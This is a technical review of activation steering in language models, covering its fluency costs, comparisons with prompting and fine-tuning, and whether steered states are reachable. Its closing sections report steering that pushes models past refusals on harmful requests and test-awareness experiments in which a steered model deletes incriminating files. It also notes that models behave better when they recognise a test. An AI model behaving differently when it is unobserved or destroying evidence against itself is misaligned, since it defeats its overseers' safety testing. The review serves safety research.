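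Another approach is to limit the divergence first. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), which steers models towards shorter reasoning, derives an upper bound on the KL divergence between outputs before and after steering, and uses it to set the steering strength. As the table of minimum divergences shows, no method can raise a behaviour's frequency from 1 per cent to much more than 10 per cent within a limit of 0.14 nats per answer.

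### The same calculation for activations

The theorem about reweighting also applies to populations of activations. As an idealisation, suppose neutral and cheerful activations are both normally distributed, with averages μ₀ and μ₁ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The difference of means is v = μ₁ − μ₀, and the separation between the groups, in units of their spread, is Δ, where

Δ² = vᵀΣ⁻¹v

At strength α, the steered group's KL divergence from the cheerful group is ½(α − 1)²Δ², and from the neutral group ½α²Δ². With Δ = 2, the numbers are:

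| Strength α | Divergence from cheerful group (nats) | Divergence from neutral group (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 |

At α = 1 the steered group matches the cheerful one, as in the earlier example. Above α = 1, the measured departure grows with the square of α − 1. At α = 3 the average steered activation is four standard deviations past the cheerful average, and only about 3 in 100,000 cheerful activations are that far out or farther in the same direction.

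In the idealised case, no cleverer method could avoid the departure that this overshoot causes. The best detector of cheerfulness here is a linear readout, aᵀh with a = Σ⁻¹v. Reweighting the cheerful population by exp(λaᵀh) raises the readout's average with the smallest possible departure. For a normal distribution, this reweighting shifts the population by λΣa, which equals λv, a multiple of the difference of means. A curved path or a generative model therefore could not raise the readout as far with a smaller departure than adding that multiple does.

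### Paying for the wrong direction

Achieving the smallest departure requires knowing the right direction. In an invented example with two coordinates, natural activations have variance 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and the concept readout is the sum of the two coordinates. The task is to raise the readout by 1. If the whole population shifts by δ, the size of the departure is ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance of natural activations.

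| Shift | Rise in readout | Length of shift | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), along the readout | 1 | 0.71 | 12.6 |
| (0.990, 0.0099), the cheapest | 1 | 0.99 | 0.495 |

The shift along the readout is shorter than the shift along the better direction, but half of it is in a coordinate that hardly ever varies. It produces a departure of 12.6 nats, although the same change in the readout requires only 0.495. For a given departure, a developer can raise the readout five times as far with the better direction.

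The shift that produces a given change in behaviour with the smallest departure is always proportional to Σa, where a is the readout. The difference of means points in this direction if the population is normally distributed and the concept counts as present whenever the readout exceeds some threshold. A classifier trained to detect the concept gives a itself, which generally requires a larger departure. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves a related result about distance: the difference of means gives the shortest route across the boundary between two groups if the direction that separates them is a principal axis of the covariance, one of the perpendicular axes of the cloud of activations. The readout in the example is not a principal axis, so the difference of means gives a longer route there but leads to a much less unusual activation.

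The tests by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this pattern, although they concern changes in the model's predictions. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, vectors from classifiers disturbed predictions for unrelated words more than the team's own method did, by median factors of 2.0, 3.1 and 3.6 respectively. The factors for difference-of-means vectors were smaller.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the gain came from correcting the direction, by running the same procedure as if steps in all directions were equally disruptive. Disturbance of unrelated words rose by median factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5. This gain is modest compared with the factor of 25 in the invented example, although the real directions differed far more in how disruptive they were, by a factor of more than a million in GPT-2. The correction helps only if the concept's readout combines more and less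 disruptive directions. If the readout in the example were the first coordinate alone, moving along it would already be optimal. In the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, where directions differed less, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

At the last activation, the smallest departure needed for a given change can be described exactly, even when the change is large. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) average the vectors the model uses to score tokens, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. They add the direction of a concept classifier to this average, then look for the activation that produces the new average. Whenever a smallest departure exists for a given classifier score, it has this form. It also disturbs other predictions least, provided the classifier is accurate everywhere and the concept's probability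 can vary independently of everything else.

Park and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 4B with a sentence that called for a verb such as "maintain". Adding the classifier's direction straight to the activation gave substantial probability to unrelated words such as "to" on the way to producing "maintains". Their method moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". It applies only to the final step of the computation, while most steering happens many layers earlier.

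### Moving one group onto another

To reproduce the whole target group rather than raise one readout, steering must move the average activation to the target group's average. *Representation Surgery* proves that adding the difference of means at α = 1 does this with the smallest squared change among maps that multiply activations by a matrix and add a vector.

Its other map, which also matches covariances, steered more strongly but made the text less probable. In GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 25 per cent to 16 per cent when the map matched only averages, and to 9 per cent when it also matched covariances. Perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively. One possible reason for the rise is that the maps were based on the last token of each sentence but applied at every step of generation.

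*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* tests the idea that full transport is the natural stopping point. Its method, Linear-AcT, fits a separate map T(a) = ωa + β for each coordinate a of the activation and moves it part of the way:

(1 − λ)a + λT(a)

Here λ = 1 is full transport. When the method steered Gemma 2 2B towards seven concepts, a judge model's probability that the concept was present peaked near λ = 1, at a median of 0.87. Above that, perplexity rose quickly and the concept became less common. The idealised calculation predicts the rise in perplexity but not the decline in the concept, since a linear readout would keep rising.

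A version that only shifted the averages peaked at about 2.5 instead of 1. If the groups had equal covariances, the two versions would be nearly the same and both would reach the target at 1. For toxicity in the same model, however, the two did equally well. Both cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2 per cent to less than 0.6 per cent and lowered MMLU scores by between one and two percentage points.

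Real networks do not meet all the assumptions of the Gaussian calculation. The two groups have different spreads, and averages and covariances do not fully describe natural activations. Linear-AcT treats coordinates as independent, although many vary together. Later layers respond abruptly near the edge of a basin, so the behaviour need not follow any linear readout. A difference of means may also contain the incidental features that Xenos and colleagues tried to remove. The finite KL figures compare smooth approximations of the two groups, because the exact divergence would be infinite after almost any shift.

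The calculation for whole texts needs none of these assumptions and gives a true minimum for the change in output. The Gaussian figures only illustrate how the size of the departure might vary inside the model.

### Behaviour that is rare or unheard of

A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the required departure, −log p(C), is finite for any behaviour that some text could show, even one absent from the training data. The required departure also grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. A behaviour found in one text in a million requires 13.8 nats, three times as much as one found in one text in a hundred.

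The guarantee of quality is weaker when the behaviour is rare. If 0.1 per cent of the model's texts are garbled and the behaviour appears in one text in a million, every selected text could be garbled without exceeding the limit of 1/p(C). Errors in detecting the behaviour also matter more when it is rare. At the same frequency, a detector that wrongly accepts one text in 10,000 would accept about 100 false examples for every real one.

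A new combination of familiar features may be harmless. If 1 per cent of texts are cheerful, 1 per cent are about tax law and the two are independent, producing only cheerful texts about tax law requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. The model may never have seen such a text, but it has learned both features. Whether it can combine them well depends on how it generalises, which the KL divergence does not measure.

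Every steering method must lose fluency to meet a request for more of a quality than readable text can contain. Suppose a judge scores cheerfulness by the share of cheerful words, and no readable text scores above 30 per cent. A request for 60 per cent requires only a finite departure from the model's usual distribution, since the model gives some probability to "wonderful wonderful wonderful". But even the ideal reweighting then consists entirely of unreadable text. If the user would also be satisfied with a cheerful story in ordinary words, the loss comes from the scoring rule and not from the behaviour itself.

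For activations, the Gaussian formula gives a penalty at any distance, but there are few or no data to support it at large distances. With Δ = 2, steering at α = 4 puts the average activation six standard deviations beyond the cheerful average. Only about one cheerful activation in a billion would lie that far out, and Luo and colleagues trained their generative model on a billion activations of all kinds. At higher strengths, there are no natural examples of good activations for fitting either a Gaussian or a learned model. Linear-AcT avoids this kind of extrapolation when removing a behaviour by leaving unchanged any coordinate outside the range seen in its example texts, but it has no such limit when adding one.

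## Can prompting or fine-tuning produce the same behaviour without the loss?

If a model writes fluently about carrots when a user asks it to, then the topic doesn't require bad text, and any garbled text that a carrot vector produces comes from the vector. Prompting only produces activations that the unaltered network can reach, so a successful prompt also shows that the network has natural states for the behaviour. Fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the original network has such states, because training the weights on examples of the behaviour changes which states are natural.

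### Sixty concepts in eight models

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with three steering methods. They tested SmolLM3 3B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters), each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. They used 60 everyday concepts, such as carrot, kidney, golf and furniture. For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens from neutral requests such as "Tell a story".

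The five methods brought in the concept in different ways:

- Prompting added a sentence describing the model as, for example, an expert on carrots.
- Fine-tuning trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, on 400 sentences about the concept.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) added a difference of means to every new token.
- Inference-time intervention (ITI) pushed activations in the direction that a classifier used to recognise the concept.
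- Linear-AcT, the transport method described earlier, moved each coordinate with its own map.

A judge model, OLMo 2 32B, rated each text from 0 to 2 on concept, fluency and relevance to the request. To check the judge, the six authors rated about 1,200 of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Their scores matched the judge's for 84 per cent of texts on concept, 85 per cent on fluency and 69 per cent on relevance. Many of the disagreements on relevance arose because the judge, unlike the authors, gave full marks to texts that only elaborated on the request, such as a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief".

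In the base models, steering that introduced the concept also made the text significantly less fluent and relevant. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods. Prompting and fine-tuning produced both more of the concept and more fluent text. When Macocco and colleagues steered SmolLM3 towards carrots with Linear-AcT, it repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". A fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, asked for a myth, wrote about a lone carrot that thrived through a long, dark night. Four of the six authors had helped to develop Linear-AcT, so they had no obvious reason to favour prompting.

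The loss was therefore avoidable for these concepts. Macocco and colleagues tested each steering method at only one setting, but prompting did better on both scores, and changing the steering strength would normally improve one score and worsen the other.

### Perplexity and repeated text

Many steering studies measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when another language model predicts the steered text well. Macocco and colleagues averaged perplexity and fluency ratings for each of 48 combinations of model and method, counting no intervention as a method, and found a rank correlation of zero between the two averages. The type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

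Four of their sample texts show what goes wrong. The perplexities are theirs, and the ratios come from counting words without regard to capitals.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.5 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.86 |

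The garbled text has the lowest perplexity, like the repeated words from the small Gemma model described earlier. The question about the carrot is grammatical, but it is short and puts "carrot" where a reader would expect something else.

The type-token ratio has weaknesses too. Shuffling the words of a text leaves it unchanged, and longer texts score lower because common words recur. It worked well here because the steered models mostly failed by repeating themselves, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler damage. Perplexity's correlation of zero concerns averages across different models and methods. For one model and one vector, perplexity may still track the damage until repetition sets in.

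These results weaken some earlier evidence for steering with little loss. The adaptive rule of Vogels and colleagues had about the same average perplexity as fixed strengths, but this doesn't show that the answers were equally readable. Evidence of harm is also open to doubt, because part of the rise in perplexity in *Representation Surgery* could reflect unusual wording rather than bad writing. Perplexity on a fixed text such as Wikipedia avoids the problem of repetition, but it cannot measure how well the steered model writes. The tradeoff curves for generative repair are more reliable in this respect because Luo and colleagues had a judge rate fluency.

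### Prompting against stronger steering methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) designed *AxBench*, the source of the AxBench scores in earlier sections, to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions and had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B answer ten instructions for each. They tried 14 strengths per vector, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. For prompting, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. With every steering method, the answers became steadily less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased.

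Two later methods narrowed or closed the gap with prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced RePS, which trains an intervention to make answers with the concept more likely than answers without it. Jin and colleagues trained the flow network described earlier, and put its scores beside published ones for steering at layer 20:

| Method | Overall score, Gemma 2 2B | Overall score, Gemma 2 9B |
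|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| RePS | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Flow network | 1.03 | 1.19 |

On concepts absent from its training, the flow network scored 1.02 against 0.76 for prompting on the smaller model, but only 1.11 against 1.09 on the larger one. So prompting does not always beat steering. However, this method is far more complex than adding a single vector, since the flow network has 98 million trained parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger.

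Some of the original gap came from badly chosen vectors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that selecting sparse autoencoder directions by their effect on the model's output improved their scores nearly threefold. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched such directions to the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. With some sets of tags, steering then did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still not as well as prompting. They point out that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That advantage matters for judging steering techniques, but not for whether a model can produce the behaviour without bad text.

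The gap between steering and prompting also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests behaviours at three levels of detail on Gemma 2 9B. From the coarsest level to the finest, the combined score fell from 2.76 to 0.07 for difference-of-means steering and from 2.94 to 1.72 for RePS, while prompting stayed at around 3.0. At the coarsest level, steering could match or beat prompting. A single direction may be enough to produce a broad trait but far too imprecise for a detailed one.

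### Imitating a prompt from inside the model

A prompt changes behaviour by changing activations, so we can treat it as a form of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, do this by running the model twice on the same answer, with and without the steering prompt. For token i, the prompt's effect is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

If we add Δᵢ to the last activation of each token in the unprompted run, the model makes exactly the predictions it would have made with the prompt. So if a prompt can produce a behaviour fluently, some change to the activations can produce it equally fluently. The practical difficulty is finding that change without running the prompt.

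Difference-of-means steering approximates prompting poorly because it shifts every token's activations by the same amount. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the prompt strongly changed the activations of some tokens and barely affected others. Suppose a prompt moves the activations of four successive tokens by 0, 0, 4 and 0 units along the steering vector. A constant vector that moves the third token's activations by 4 units also moves those of the other three by 4 units each, for a total of 16 units instead of 4.

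Their own method lets the push depend on the activation:

h ← h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly it is applied at each token. Training fits all three to the prompted activations or to the text the prompted model generated. The training set can exclude answers in which prompting failed, so the method could outperform the prompts it learned from. Its best configurations compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on steering towards personas, but not on every benchmark tested.

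*Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes this method in a comparison of 23 methods on the two Gemma models. These are results for 50 concepts on the 2B model, as changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Standard prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
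| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Imitation of prompting, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Flow network | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference-of-means steering lost 0.83 points of fluency for each point of concept gained, while the imitation of prompting lost 0.05. Nearly all the fluency loss in difference-of-means steering therefore seems to come from the method.

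It is less clear whether these methods can avoid losing relevance. LoRA added more of the concept to answers than prompts written for each concept did, but it also lost more relevance, and the imitation of prompting increased both effects further. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since an answer that dwells on an unrelated concept has less room for what the user asked. But the standard prompt added less of the concept than prompts written for each concept and still lost more relevance, so part of the loss depends on how well the method fits the concept into the answer.

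Every steering method in this comparison that produced more of the concept than tailored prompts also did more harm, averaged over eleven side effects. But prompting has no strength setting, so the comparison cannot show whether a prompt that raised the concept score by 1.31 would do less harm. The flow network may also have been at a disadvantage, because every method except full fine-tuning trained on the same 500 concepts. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the flow network overtook prompting only when the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

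Some methods did even worse when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. Difference-of-means steering reduced fluency by 0.58, compared with 0.26 in English, while the loss with tailored prompts stayed below 0.02. The method that imitates prompting kept its fluency and its gain in concept score, but the flow network's gain in concept score fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

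### Models that resist steering

In the instruction-tuned models that Macocco and colleagues tested, all three steering methods left the concept scores barely above those of unsteered models. When the models were asked to imagine a world, their answers were competent but didn't reflect the concept. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2, but because the methods hardly steered the models, this doesn't show that steering can avoid the loss.

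AxBench and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* steer only instruction-tuned models, so such models can be steered. But their results for difference-of-means steering are poor, and the large gains come from trained interventions. Macocco and colleagues tested only one setting per method, so they could not tell whether stronger steering would have overcome the resistance or only damaged the text. The question matters in practice because most deployed chatbots are instruction-tuned.

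The evidence on model size conflicts. Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew, perhaps because larger models have stronger biases. Braun and colleagues found stronger control and less damage in larger models. The tasks may explain the difference. A summary can be cheerful and still do what the user asked, so following instructions better shouldn't make a model harder to steer towards cheerfulness. But mentioning carrots is irrelevant to a request to describe a sound, so a model that follows instructions better may be harder to steer towards mentioning them.

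### Removal, fine control and behaviours that prompts can't produce

For toxicity, the ranking of methods reversed. When Macocco and colleagues gave the models text designed to provoke toxic output, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. For prompting, they instructed the models to write harmless, polite or compassionate continuations. For fine-tuning, they used 455 examples of toxic openings followed by harmless continuations.

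This doesn't show that steering removes toxicity without loss. The judge rated only toxicity, so non-toxic gibberish would have received a perfect score, and the published fluency scores come from the experiments on adding concepts. A fair comparison would need fluency scores for the detoxified text. The researchers also tried to remove only toxicity, and they acknowledge that more elaborate prompts might do better.

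Steering may still be better than prompting at suppressing a concept, because an instruction in the prompt competes with everything else there, including a user's attempts to override it. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS continued to suppress concepts under attacks that defeated instructions to avoid them. Even though fluent text that avoids a concept exists, a prompt may not reliably produce it when the rest of the input encourages the concept.

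Another reason to prefer steering is that it allows finer control. A developer can raise α by a tenth, but it is hard to write a prompt that asks for only slightly more cheerfulness. Braun and colleagues found that steering could also change summaries more than prompting could in small models, though the two were about equally effective in larger ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, a prompt for positive summaries gave Llama 3.2 1B an average sentiment of 0.27, while steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at 2. A separate check, which seems to concern steering for readability, suggests how much such strengths reduce fluency. A judge's average fluency rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.93 at a strength of 1 and 0.45 at 2.

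Braun and colleagues got the best balance by combining prompting with steering. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B reached an average sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. In the fluency check, the score was 0.99 at the lower strength and 0.69 at the higher one. The prompt can apparently produce most of the change in sentiment, so the vector has to add less. At high strengths, the combination also ruined the text.

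Prompting is a poor comparison when a model has learned to refuse the request. Braun and colleagues found that prompts for toxic summaries rarely worked, and that steering alone produced toxicity mainly at strengths above about 2, where the text often became a loop of toxic words. Combining a prompt with moderate steering made Llama 3.2 3B much more toxic without its writing breaking down completely, so the breakdown under steering alone was at least partly avoidable.

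If no prompt produces a behaviour, there is no fluent prompted text to compare with the steered text. A developer with suitable training examples might be able to get fluent text showing the behaviour by fine-tuning the model. That text would show that the behaviour is compatible with good writing, but not that the original model has natural internal states that combine the two.

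## Do steered states show what the unsteered model would do?

Researchers also steer models to learn about them. If steering makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, they may conclude that its safety training is fragile. If a model misbehaves when steering weakens its awareness of being tested, they may conclude that it would misbehave in real use. Both conclusions are about the unsteered model, so fluent text from the steered model isn't enough to support them. The steered states must also resemble states that the model could form without steering.

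Mishra and colleagues proved that the resemblance is almost never exact. With probability one, no prompt produces the same activations as steering does.

### Why no prompt matches

The proof extends a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Let F(s; Θ) be the activation at the last token of a text s, in a model with weights Θ, and let v include the steering strength. A prompt s′ reproduces the steered activation of s only if

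g = ‖F(s′; Θ) − F(s; Θ) − v‖²

is zero. With smooth activation functions, F is real-analytic in the weights, which means that near any point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points on a line. To show that a match has probability zero, it is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which g is not zero.

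Mishra and colleagues do this for three kinds of steering vector:

- **A random vector.** At v = 0, g is the squared distance between the states of two different prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that this is not always zero.
- **A difference of means.** This vector depends on the weights, so Mishra and colleagues construct special weights for several cases. In one case, the activation depends only on the length of the text. A match would then require all the example texts with the concept to have one length and all those without it to have another, which they assume never happens in practice.
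- **A vector chosen to match.** Someone could pick two texts and set v to the exact difference between their states, which guarantees a match at one token. But steering adds the same v at the next token, where the difference between the two texts has changed, so the match almost surely ends there.

The probability here is over a model's random initial weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a finite amount of training preserves the result. The theorem also assumes that activations can take any real value, whereas computers store them with limited precision. In 16-bit numbers, an activation of Llama 3.1 8B has 2^65,536 possible values. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than activation values, and some prompts must share a state. Counting alone therefore can't rule out that some prompt produces a particular steered state,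 though it doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a model stored in 4-bit numbers and got similar results.

### Searching for a matching prompt

These experiments used three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A refusal vector was subtracted on ten harmful requests, and an "evil persona" vector was added on ten other questions.

The first experiment tested whether an algorithm could recover the prompt from the activations. The algorithm tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, with a distance close to zero between the correct token's activation and the target. When the activations were steered, it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model, because even the nearest candidate's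 activation was far from the target.

When they made the algorithm accept the nearest token anyway, it usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The model then answered that prompt as if unsteered. So the nearest natural state the search found was usually the one steering had started from. This would happen if the states of different tokens are further apart than steering moves them. Suppose v is 3 units long and the states of any two tokens are at least 10 units apart. The steered state is then 3 units from its starting point and at least 7 from any other token's state.

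The search considered only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues tested longer ones in the second experiment. They put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request and compared the resulting activations with steered ones. As they added examples, the distance between the two grew in Llama and rose only slightly in the other models. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama sometimes stopped refusing, even though its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that long prompts and steering reach a similar result by different internal means.

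Distance alone is weak evidence that a prompt has failed to reproduce the shift from steering. Suppose steering moves a state 3 units along v. A long prompt moves the same state 3 units along v and another 10 units at right angles to v, because the context now contains pages of other text. Although the prompt reproduced the entire shift along v, it left the state 10 units from the steered one, up from 3.

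A model can also produce identical text from different internal states. When Mishra and colleagues told Llama 3.2 1B to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations differed from the steered ones.

### Exact and approximate reachability

The theorem applies equally to every nonzero steering strength. A strength of 0.000001 makes a state unreachable, just as a strength of 100 does, but would have no noticeable effect on the text. Unreachability therefore can't explain why the text gets worse as the strength rises.

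Even if no prompt produces a steered state exactly, some prompt may produce a state close to it. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. A model with a limited context window has only finitely many prompts, so there must be gaps between its reachable states, but the theorem doesn't bound their width. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to future work.

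For most purposes, a steered state would only need to be approximately reachable, meaning that some prompt produces a state within a small distance ε of it. How small ε must be depends on the later layers. They may remove the difference if both states lie in the same error-correcting basin, but near the edge of a basin, a much smaller difference could change the model's answer.

The theorem is also about vectors that stay the same from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte's calculation adds to each token's last activation exactly the change that a prompt would have caused. The resulting states are reachable by construction, so steering can stay within the reachable set.

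### Weakness to steering and weakness to prompts

Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model past its safeguards does not prove that a prompt could do the same. They want benchmarks to report vulnerability to steering and vulnerability to prompts separately. This is sound advice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect prompts to fail, because an attacker needs to reproduce only the behaviour, not the exact internal state.

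Their comparison of attacks is better evidence. They tried steering and a simple text-only attack on 572 harmful requests and counted how often the model did not refuse:

| Model | No attack (%) | Text-only attack (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

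Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal states. In five of the six models without this training, the text attack's success rate was within seven percentage points of steering's, so weakness to steering was a fair guide to weakness to text attacks. In the adversarially trained model, weakness to steering was a badly misleading guide, although the failure of one simple text attack doesn't show that every prompt would fail. The success rates also depend on searching the answers for standard refusal phrases, so a nonsensical answer would count as a success for the attacker.

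### Right answers by the wrong route

Steering a model to find out how it works can also mislead researchers, because the steered model may give the expected answer for an unexpected reason. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

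In their example, each of three units outputs zero unless its weighted input is high enough. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. The difference of means between the A and B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
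| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B states into A. In the second, the score comes from unit 1, as it does for a natural A state. In the first, the score comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural state activates. If we move that steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), unit 3 turns off and the score drops to zero, so steering worked in this case only because it moved the state away from the natural ones.

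A hidden pathway can also change behaviour that nobody has tested. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a number that depends on the context. Natural states never produce C when this number is below 1, but the first steered state produces it whenever the number is above 0.75. A researcher who tried only values below 0.75 would miss the difference. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and testing it in varied contexts, though nobody can test every context.

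Whether a departure is a problem depends on the claim. A developer who only wants answer A may not care which unit produced it, but a researcher who concludes that units 1 and 2 produced it would be wrong.

Grant and colleagues had no general method for recognising pernicious departures. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested some candidate methods by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers stayed the same. They then altered activations to change a verb's number or a pronoun's gender, and switched the pathways off to see which successful changes had depended on them.

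Distance to the nearest natural state was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine or came through a hidden pathway. It scored 0.21 to 0.46 for pronouns and at most 0.62 for verbs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score below 0.5 means that successes through hidden pathways were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

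A test on later layers did better. It held each later neuron within the range it takes when the unsteered model gives the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version helped in some cases, but no test was reliable for pathways of this second kind.

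In unmodified models, at most 0.2 per cent of successful mean-difference interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is reassuring about simple vectors on short grammatical tasks, but checking for out-of-range neurons caught at most 2.6 per cent of cases where a planted pathway kept every neuron within range.

Vectors found by optimisation deserve more suspicion. Liu and Chen searched for directions that changed the pronoun in models with the more visible kind of planted pathway. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. A vector trained only for its effect may therefore work through a route that the unsteered model never uses, even when a natural route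 is available.

### Steering against awareness of being tested

This question matters for safety testing because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. The AI developer Anthropic therefore steers its models to reduce their awareness of being tested and checks whether they behave worse. It reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks.

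Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) covers 14 steering vectors. Ten were directions from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and another describing it as real. Anthropic subtracted each vector at every token in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as the model deleting evidence against itself.

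Without steering, the model wrote in over 80 per cent of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. All 14 vectors made such remarks less common, and some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random autoencoder directions of the same length as the other autoencoder vectors. These reduced the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence that disturbance alone did not produce the effects of the 14 vectors. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent in a test of research sabotage but stayed at zero in a test of financial crime.

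The control has limits, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, and random directions had almost no side effects in the tests by Ong and colleagues. Random autoencoder directions are a fairer comparison than entirely random ones because they usually correspond to something the model represents. But the four vectors from contrasting prompts kept their own lengths, so the control didn't match them even in length.

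Anthropic adjusted the steering strengths by hand and excluded garbled transcripts. This removes obvious damage, but Braun and colleagues found that steered models invent facts in well-formed sentences before their text breaks down. In one scenario, the steered Claude model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action with little thought about ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. If either is right, the deletion would be weak evidence of how the unsteered model behaves in real use.

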